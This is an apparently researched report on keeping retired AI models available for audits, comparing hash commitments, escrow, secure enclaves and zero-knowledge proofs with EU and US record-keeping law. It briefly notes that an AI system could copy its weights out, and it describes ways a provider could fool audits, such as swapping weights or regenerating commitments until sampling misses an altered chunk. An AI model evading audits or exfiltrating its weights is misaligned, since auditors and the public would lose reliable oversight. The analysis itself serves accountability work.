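Developers' main objection to keeping models available is cost. Mowshowitz doesn't know how high the cost would be, but thinks developers should keep major releases available anyway, at a higher price and with worse performance if necessary. Researchers can usually tolerate that better than ordinary customers can, since an audit can run overnight.

Publishing weights would move the running costs to the people who use the model, but would also let competitors study it closely. Mowshowitz considers it unreasonable to ask Anthropic to reveal its trade secrets. The vale.rocks essay also notes that an old model may share valuable techniques with newer ones. This is a good reason not to require publication, but a weaker one against supervised access through an API, which Anthropic already provides for Opus 3 without publishing the weights.

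Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights. If Anthropic discovered that a model it had released some time ago could help people build biological weapons, keeping the weights might be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out. Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made a promise it might have to break.

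A reader replied that Anthropic could store the weights offline in a high-security facility, let safety researchers study them there and set a date for deleting them. Offline storage would make theft much harder, and researchers could try to find out why earlier tests had missed the danger. Some risk would remain, so an explicit exception for extreme cases would make Anthropic's promise more credible. Most models don't pose this kind of danger, and keeping an old copy of one should add little to the risk a developer already accepts by storing its newer, more capable models.

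Deleting a model too soon also prevents the developer from restoring it later. Anthropic could not have brought Claude Fable 5 back in July 2026 if it had destroyed the weights when the US government forced it to withdraw the model.

Older models can also be easier to misuse. The vale.rocks essay points out that early models often lack good safeguards and may, for example, explain how to make a pipe bomb. A developer that restores public access to one takes on that risk again, along with the bad publicity. It could add a modern filter, but that would change the refusal rate, which an auditor might want to check. For an audit, it would be better to give a few vetted researchers the original setup, or at least to record the new filter's decisions separately.

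The argument about the models' own welfare is the most contentious, but the case for keeping weights doesn't depend on it. Willison, quoted by Mowshowitz, dismisses the idea that Claude 3 Opus has morally relevant preferences about its retirement, but is still "100% in favor of archiving model weights".

There is less agreement about who should decide when outsiders can use the archived models. If users pay the developer for access, as Johnson and Obradovich suggest, people without much money may be unable to check a result. The developer could also refuse a journalist working on an exposé, as the vale.rocks essay warns. An independent host could make these decisions instead, but the developer would first have to trust it with the weights.

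## Could escrow or cryptographic proof stand in for access?

Keeping an old model online costs money, and publishing its weights lets anyone copy them. A developer that won't do either could still give outsiders something to check. It could publish a fingerprint of the weights, periodically prove that it still has the file, or deposit a copy with a third party. It could also run a test in a way that lets outsiders verify which weights produced the answers.

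In a dispute, the auditor often needs to put new questions to the old model, and most of these arrangements don't allow that unless the developer cooperates.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | Can they get new answers? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Whether a file produced later is the one the developer registered | No | Proposal |
| Proof of retention | Whether the developer still has that file | No | Proposal for AI; systems exist for cloud storage |
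| Escrow | Whatever the release terms allow | Yes, if the terms allow it and the model still runs | Proposal for AI; California requires it for voting software |
| Test in secure hardware | Which software and weights produced a result | Only if the developer loads the weights again | Two evaluations of a Google model in 2026 |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether registered weights produced an output | Only if the developer computes them | Prototypes |

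### A fingerprint of the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same hash. A developer can therefore make a hash commitment, which means publishing the model's hash without revealing the model.

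The developer has to publish the hash before or during the audit, somewhere it can't edit later, and the auditor saves the hash with the results. If the weights become available years later, through a lawsuit or because the developer releases them, anyone who has the file can hash it again and compare the two hashes. The developer could also make the hash part of the model's name, so that every auditor who logs the name also logs the hash.

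In the invented dispute over whether the refusal rate was 12% or 4%, a matching hash would show that the developer hadn't rerun the test on a retrained model. But someone independent needs access to the file to compute its hash, and the hash doesn't help anyone run the model.

A hash also does not show which weights a server used, because a provider can print the correct hash beside an answer from a different model. Lim and Yong (2026) write in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name".

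A hash can also fail to match when the model is essentially the same. Storing the weights with fewer digits or in another format changes the hash, so a provider that converts one snapshot for several kinds of chips would have to publish a hash for each version. Lim and Yong would also register the tokeniser, the rule for choosing the next token and the software version, among other things. For a hosted model, the list should include the safety filters and hidden instructions. Someone could guess a short instruction and confirm the guess by hashing it, so the developer would have to add a secret random string to the instruction before hashing it.

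### Does the developer still have the file?

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, including retired ones that hardly anyone uses, but outsiders can't tell whether it does. Customers of storage companies have a similar problem. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues point out in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that a storage company may discard data that customers rarely use and resell the space, or hide an accidental loss to protect its reputation.

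A checker can use a hash tree to test whether a model's weight file has changed. The developer first cuts the file into about a million blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the hashes in pairs, repeats this until one hash is left, and publishes that hash, called the root. Later, the checker picks 300 blocks at random. For each, the developer sends the block and the 20 neighbouring hashes on the path up to the root. The checker recalculates the path, and the result matches the published root only if the block is unchanged.

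Suppose the developer has lost 1% of the blocks. Each random pick has a 99% chance of landing on an intact block, so the chance of catching the loss is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. A second check with fresh blocks raises it to 99.8%. The number of blocks in the file hardly matters, so the check stays cheap for very large models. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that 460 blocks are enough for a 99% chance.

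Random checks usually miss small losses. If one block in a million is missing, checking 300 blocks at random will find it 0.03% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues solve this with error-correcting codes, which add redundant blocks to the file. The developer can then repair a small loss, and the checks can catch any loss too large to repair.

Each check of a plain hash tree also reveals 300 blocks of the weights. Ateniese and colleagues avoid this by attaching a tag to each block, so that the party storing the file can combine the chosen blocks into a response of little more than a thousand bits. Their method assumes that the file's owner makes the tags with a secret key and a different party stores the file. An AI developer would fill both roles and could use the key to forge responses. An auditor with temporary access to the weights would therefore have to make the tags.

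A more basic problem is that the checks prove only that the developer still has whatever file it registered. A developer could register a file of zeros, store it faithfully and pass every check. Someone has to link the root to the real model during the audit, either by hashing the weights or by using hardware that hashes them as it loads them. After retirement, the best remaining option is to run the stored file and compare its answers statistically with saved ones, but that requires the access the auditor lacks.

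Proof of retention is cheap, since storing a few terabytes costs a few hundred dollars a year, and it creates no new copy for anyone to steal. Researchers are still improving the method for ordinary files. *AccNimbus*, by MacDonald, Niroula and colleagues, does so for cloud storage. For AI models, proof of retention would let outsiders check a promise like Anthropic's, but the developer would still decide whether anyone could use the model.

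### Depositing a copy

Escrow moves that decision partly to a third party. The developer deposits an encrypted copy, the escrow agent checks it against the published hash, and a contract says when the agent may release the model or run it. The trigger could be a court order, the developer's closure, a dispute that a neutral panel accepts, or a fixed date. The contract could also tie release to risk, for example by having the agent publish the weights once freely available models are at least as capable in every dangerous area the developer tracks. Publication would then add little danger, and anyone could check the old audit. But that might take years, so an auditor with a current dispute would want the agent to run tests in the meantime.

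If the agent can run tests, escrow comes closest to ordinary access. The agent could send the model the 1,000 disputed questions and some new ones. But the answers would depend on what the developer had deposited. If the developer had left out the safety filter, the model might refuse far fewer questions than the auditor counted, and the auditor's count would look wrong.

California has long required escrow for voting software. Under the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations*, nobody may use a voting system in the state unless its source code is in an approved escrow facility. The deposit is due within ten business days of the state's approval, according to California Statutes' *§ 19212 Approved source codes*, and must include complete instructions for building and configuring the software. The copy must come directly from the US Election Assistance Commission, the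 federal agency that certifies voting systems, or from the laboratory that tested the system, so the vendor can't have one version tested and deposit another.

The state can use the deposit. A 2007 version of the California Code, since replaced, let the Secretary of State open it during an investigation, or to check that the software on a voting machine was identical to the approved version. Federal certification has similar rules, although manufacturers take part voluntarily. Under the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023), the laboratory delivers the source code, its file signatures, the executable program and a detailed description of the build environment. The build environment corresponds to a language model's serving setup.

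These rules would be hard to copy for AI because testers seldom have the model's weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a readable copy of a frontier model so that it could keep its test questions secret. So the developer would have to deposit the weights, and someone would have to confirm that they came from the tested model.

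The escrow agent would also have to keep the model working for years. Voting machines pose the same problem, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission processes requests to replace their end-of-life hardware. The agent would have to move old models to newer chips, then resend saved prompts to check that the answers still looked the same.

Security is the strongest objection to escrow. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) warn in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that remote evaluations expose models to theft and manipulation, including by governments. Their warning is about evaluators, but any copy deposited with an escrow agent also gives thieves another target. The agent could keep the copy offline and divide the decryption key among several people, but the model would be exposed again whenever the agent ran it. No major developer appears to have deposited a commercial model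 for auditors to use.

### A test inside secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a protected area that encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the software it loaded. The manufacturer's certificates show that the signature came from a genuine chip. The person checking the report sends a random number for the chip to include, which stops anyone from presenting an old report as new (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026).

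Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for audits:

1. The enclave starts and produces an attestation of its own software, along with a new encryption key.
2. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and test code.
3. The enclave hashes everything it has received, runs the test and signs a statement that links those hashes to the result.
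4. The signed statement goes into a public log.

This prevents a developer from hashing a file of zeros in place of the model's weights, because the enclave hashes the same weights it uses to answer the questions. An enclave can also link different versions of a model. If a developer has to compress the weights to fit them on a chip, the enclave can compress them and sign a statement that the smaller file came from the original.

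The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary Amazon processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without one and $0.12 on a GPU, the type of chip that usually runs language models. The enclave version produced only 1.84 tokens per second. At these rates, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours and cost about $12, which is slow but affordable for an audit.

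GPU enclaves have since removed most of this penalty. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports overhead of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one.

An attested record would remain useful after the model's retirement. If the 12% came from an attested test, the developer couldn't plausibly accuse the auditor of making up the answers. If the developer later got 4% in an enclave with the same weight hash, outsiders could rule out different weights as the reason for the change. But the developer might have run the test 20 times and published only the lowest rate. To rule this out, the developer would have to announce each run in the public log before starting it.

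The record covers only what ran in the enclave. The developer's ordinary API could be using other weights unless its servers also produce attestations. Schnabl and colleagues include a version for customers in which the enclave won't start if the weights don't match the audited hash. In a separate design with almost the same name, *Attestable Audit* (2026), an open-source server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation. Customers can then link the model they are using to an audited score without seeing the weights.

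All of this relies on the hardware manufacturer. If a chip's secret key leaks, someone could forge attestations with it, so a report publicly logged before the leak is better evidence than one that appears afterwards. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that outsiders can choose which one to trust. But each additional system is another place where the weights could leak.

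### Google's double-blind evaluations

The first test of this approach by two AI organisations was tiny. In 2024 Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, working with the non-profit OpenMined, used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows of biology data in place of their real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that data transfer and computation took 71 seconds of the 28-minute process, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* still described the method as too inefficient for frontier models.

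In August, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had used it to evaluate a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with unpublished prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 GPU, and Trask, Messing and colleagues put the overhead at under 5%.

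The double-blind evaluation was designed for secrecy rather than later replication. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. The evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. This helps with one difficulty that retirement creates, because an auditor whose questions have stayed secret can put them to the successor model without worrying that the developer trained it on them.

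The evaluations are weaker as proof of which model ran. Google couldn't remove all its proprietary code from the enclave within the project, so the evaluators had to accept some code that nobody outside had inspected. AVERI knowingly agreed to this. Outsiders also can't fully rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash. Google's own services sign and verify the attestation, so Google was part of the verification system as well as the developer and cloud operator. That may be acceptable to an evaluator who mainly wants to keep prompts out of training data, but not to one who suspects the developer of swapping models.

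It also matters who physically controls the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues expect memory encryption to stop even an attacker with access to the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* says that enclaves aren't secure by design against physical attacks, and that users have to separately assess where the hardware runs. A sceptical auditor would prefer a data centre that the developer doesn't own.

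Trask, Messing and colleagues don't describe comparing the tested weights with those behind Google's public API. The enclave also keeps nothing after it shuts down, because it destroys its memory key, so anyone who wants to repeat the test needs Google to load the weights again.

The largest models won't fit on one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the connections between several GPUs in one system. Trask, Messing and colleagues list clusters of many machines as their next step. They now see legal agreements and code review as a bigger obstacle than computing overhead. Shared standards could help. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that will inform voluntary standards.

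### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In an audit, the statement would be that the weights matching a given commitment produce a particular answer to a particular prompt. The developer runs the model, translates every step into arithmetic equations and computes a proof that the equations hold. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment without seeing the weights or having to trust a chip manufacturer.

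Cryptographic proof is difficult because models do so much arithmetic. According to *NanoZK* (2026), one pass through GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, takes more than 100 million multiplications, and some other operations don't translate directly into equations. Its measurements cover only single components much smaller than those in commercial models. *NanoZK* also notes that such a proof hides the weights from the auditor but doesn't hide the prompt from the provider, so it wouldn't keep test questions secret.

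Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, get much further by proving a score instead of a whole conversation. The developer commits to the weights, then proves the model's score on a set of texts, using a measure the auditor chose. Proving took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took less than half a second. These times cover only some of the model's operations, on texts of 512 tokens. This kind of proof might help authenticate old transcripts, because text a model wrote should be much more probable under its own weights than under another model's.

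Lim and Yong's system handles Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, by proving only a sample of the computation. It divides a run of the model into 163 chunks and commits to the values passed between them. It then proves the first chunk, the last and three chosen at random. The proof took 21 minutes to produce and 46 seconds to check. Producing separate proofs for 1,000 questions would take about two weeks, although the system can combine several questions in one proof. The system doesn't yet guarantee that the proof hides the model's weights.

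The protection a sample gives depends on the type of cheating. If a provider swapped in another model, nearly every chunk would be wrong and almost any sample would expose the swap. If it altered a single chunk in the middle, checking one answer would have a 3 in 161 (1.9%) chance of catching the change, and a 95% chance would take 160 independent checks. The provider must commit before it learns which chunks the auditor will pick. Otherwise it can keep generating new commitments until the sample misses the altered chunk. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds.

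A valid proof may still describe a slightly different model. The system's proofs cover a version of the model with simplified arithmetic, which chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time in Lim and Yong's tests. If the mismatches were independent, only about one ten-token answer in five would match the original's (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). Refusal rates might change less than exact wording, but an auditor would have to measure that before the original model is retired. Lim and Yong also warn that such a proof isn't evidence that the original model ever ran, so it can't establish what a customer received last March.

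## What does the law require to be kept?

Escrow and cryptographic proof work only if the developer agrees to take part. A law could require developers to do so, but most of the main rules in the EU, New York State, California and New York City require documents, and none clearly obliges a developer to keep a retired model, let alone keep it working.

In the invented dispute over whether a retired model refused 12% or 4% of questions, documents about the model would show what the developer built it to do. Test records would show which questions the developer asked and how it scored the answers, and logs would show how the model treated real users. An auditor would need the model itself, with its filters and settings, to see how it would answer a new question.

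| Rule | Documents about the model | Test records | Logs of use | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | 10 years | 10 years | At least 6 months | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10 years for developers outside the EU | Evaluation results, as part of the documents | No | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | 10 years, including earlier editions | 10 years for safety evaluations of the most capable models | No | No |
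| Retention order from the EU's AI Office | If the order covers them | If the order covers them | If the order covers them | Unclear |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Safety protocol, while the model is deployed plus 5 years | Same period | No | No |
| RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | 5 years, for redacted information only | 5 years, for redacted information only | No | No |
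| California's SB 53 | 5 years, for redacted information only | 5 years, for redacted information only | No | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Audit summary, until 6 months after the tool's last use | No | No | No |

### Ten years of documents, six months of logs

The EU AI Act's strictest record-keeping rules apply to high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. Article 18 requires the company that provides such a system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under Annex IV, this documentation must include the system's version, the changes made over its lifetime, the testing procedures, and dated and signed test reports. Most published studies of hosted models record much less than this, but the company has to show its documentation only to the authorities, not to outside auditors.

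Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, such as those on data protection, set a different period. The Act doesn't explicitly require logs to name the snapshot that produced each answer. A company that builds a hiring tool on a hosted model could therefore keep its logs as required and still not know which snapshot rejected an applicant.

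These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing the hosted model behind a tool counts as such a change.

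Suppose a company launches a hiring tool on 2 December 2027, using a model released that day. If the model lasts 427 days, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, it retires on 1 February 2029, but the company has to keep its documents until December 2037. For almost nine years, the authorities could read how the company tested the tool but might be unable to repeat the test.

Article 72 also requires the company to monitor how the system performs throughout its lifetime. This could reveal a change in the hosted model, but only after it has happened. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring. The Commission could recommend recording the model name returned with each answer, but the July amendments made its template voluntary.

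Article 73, which covers serious incidents, comes closer to requiring providers to preserve the system. A provider must inform the authorities before it investigates an incident in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This gives the authorities a chance to object, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep the old version. The provider of a hiring tool may also be unable to keep it if another company controls the underlying model.

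### Duties along the supply chain

Article 25 requires a company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's model to have a written agreement with that developer. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply with the Act. The agreement could also include a year's notice before the model is retired or a promise to keep a snapshot, but the Act requires neither. Facchini also reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model, and treats this as a gap in the rules rather than evidence that anyone has broken them.

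When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the European Union's July amendments require the original provider to give that company "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Outside auditors don't get this right to access, and the amendments don't mention earlier versions.

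### Old documents about general-purpose models

Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including their testing process and evaluation results, and to give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Under Article 54, developers based outside the EU generally need a representative in the EU who keeps a copy for ten years after the model's release.

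A developer that only keeps its documentation up to date could overwrite the description of an older version. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, agree to keep earlier editions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. For the most capable models, they also agree to keep descriptions and results of their safety evaluations for ten years.

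Under the code, outside evaluators should also get free access to these most capable models, but only to versions on the market. Ten years from now, the AI Office should be able to read what a developer wrote about an old snapshot, but the code doesn't ensure that anyone can prompt the snapshot.

### Can the Commission test a retired model?

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself, either to assess compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks. Developers that refuse access face fines.

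The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's API, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. This access may match or exceed what the developer gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, require the developer to turn off logging of the Commission's tests, and appoint independent experts to run them. These rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

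Such access would be enough for a thorough replication if the model still existed. The regulation doesn't mention or exclude retired models, so the Commission could reasonably demand access to a retired model if the developer has kept its weights. But the regulation doesn't forbid developers from deleting weights before the Commission asks for them.

The Commission can fine a developer up to five years after the conduct, and that period restarts each time the Commission takes a formal step such as requesting access. By the time of a fine, the developer will often have retired the model and may have deleted it.

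Outside auditors would benefit only indirectly from a Commission evaluation. The appointed experts must protect confidential information, and the European Commission's regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results. An evaluation might settle the Commission's own case without resolving a public dispute over 12% and 4%.

### Orders to preserve evidence

Regulators can also order a company to keep evidence. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to preserve internal documents and information about future changes to its recommendation algorithms until the end of that year. In January 2026 it ordered X to keep internal documents and data about the chatbot Grok until the end of 2026. The Commission mentions records but not model weights in its public descriptions of these orders.

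The July amendments gave the AI Office a similar power over AI systems. With some exceptions, the power covers systems whose provider also develops the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. The AI Office can order a company to provide access to its system and to keep "all data and documents" needed to assess compliance. Ignoring such an order can lead to a fine.

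It isn't clear whether "data" includes a model's weights. Weights are a file of numbers, so the ordinary meaning of "data" would cover them. The equivalent provision in the Digital Services Act mentions only "documents", which suggests that lawmakers deliberately chose broader wording for AI. But the new provision lists access to AI systems separately from retention of data and documents, so a developer could argue that a system is not data. The broader reading seems more natural, but a court would have to settle it.

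The AI Office could avoid some of this uncertainty if its order listed the weights, filters, hidden instructions and software. The Office would also need an access order to test the model.

Officials might also obtain a copy of a model's weights through an inspection. The European Union's amendments allow them to copy data at a company's premises in the EU, although developers may keep their weights elsewhere. A copy would survive even if the developer deleted its own, but the AI Office would have to protect it from theft.

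An order can come too late. If a national authority suspects a breach and asks the AI Office to step in, the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, so even if the authority made its request on the day of the announcement, the reply could arrive two months after the model had gone offline. The AI Office can act faster on its own initiative, but only if it knows that the model matters.

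### How New York dropped its replication rule

New York came closest to requiring replication by law. The New York State Senate's *RAISE Act* (2025), signed that December, required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". They had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

Even then, the requirement applied only "as and when reasonably possible", and only to the developer's own tests for extreme harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It gave third parties no right to see the records. It also didn't require the developer to keep the model, and without it a third party could replicate the test procedure only on a different model.

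The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original text and replaced it with a version without the replication clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so the replication clause was in force for a few weeks at most.

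Under the new version, developers must publish a report whenever they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. If a developer redacts information from a published document, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that publishes a short summary with no redactions has no explicit duty to keep the test records behind it.

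Enforcement is weaker too. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the list of violations that can lead to a fine doesn't expressly include failing to retain information.

The amended law could still lead to better preservation. Large developers can be fined for breaking their own published safety frameworks, so the state's attorney general could probably enforce a promise to preserve weights if a developer included one in its framework. A new office in the Department of Financial Services may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, which might bring back some of the test details. It is less clear whether the office could require developers to keep models.

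### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar to the amended New York law. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). It has the same five-year rule for redacted information, and it doesn't require developers to keep retired models either.

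Both laws are about catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Most outside audits are about other things, such as hiring bias or refused medical questions, so even a strict rule on safety records might not help with them.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill pending in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. It lists what a framework must cover, including how the developer protects unpublished weights from theft, but the list doesn't include preserving old model versions. The bill's sponsors have since revised the text.

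The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" covers significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a new feature, so some serving changes could count. But they count only if they require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A stricter filter that raised the refusal rate for medical questions from 12% to 19% probably wouldn't require one.

### A one-year audit of a changing model

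New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 36% of women, the ratio for women is 0.90. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

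Suppose an auditor tested a hiring tool built on `gemini-3.7-flash` on 1 September 2026. The employer could rely on the result until 1 September 2027. But Google's redirect to `gemini-3.8-flash` took effect on 8 October, 37 days later. For the remaining 328 days, or 90% of the year, the tool would no longer be running on the audited model. If it now selected 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would have fallen to 0.70, while the published summary still showed 0.90.

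A regulator could argue that a tool with a new model is a new tool and needs a new audit. The law refers to an audit of the tool in use, which supports this reading. But it doesn't define how much a tool has to change to count as a new one, and an employer may not know that the model has changed. Advance notice wouldn't solve this problem either, since Facchini found no provider whose stated notice period covers a full year.

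The audit may already be out of date when it is finished. The city's rules generally require auditors to use historical data from the tool's use. If the provider changed the model during the period the data covers, the impact ratio combines decisions from two models, and only a few of them may come from the newer one.

Local Law 144 requires employers to keep the audit summary online until six months after they last use the tool. It doesn't require them to keep the individual answers or the model's version name. An applicant who suspects that the tool became biased after the audit may therefore find only the ratio from that audit, with no record of which model was tested.
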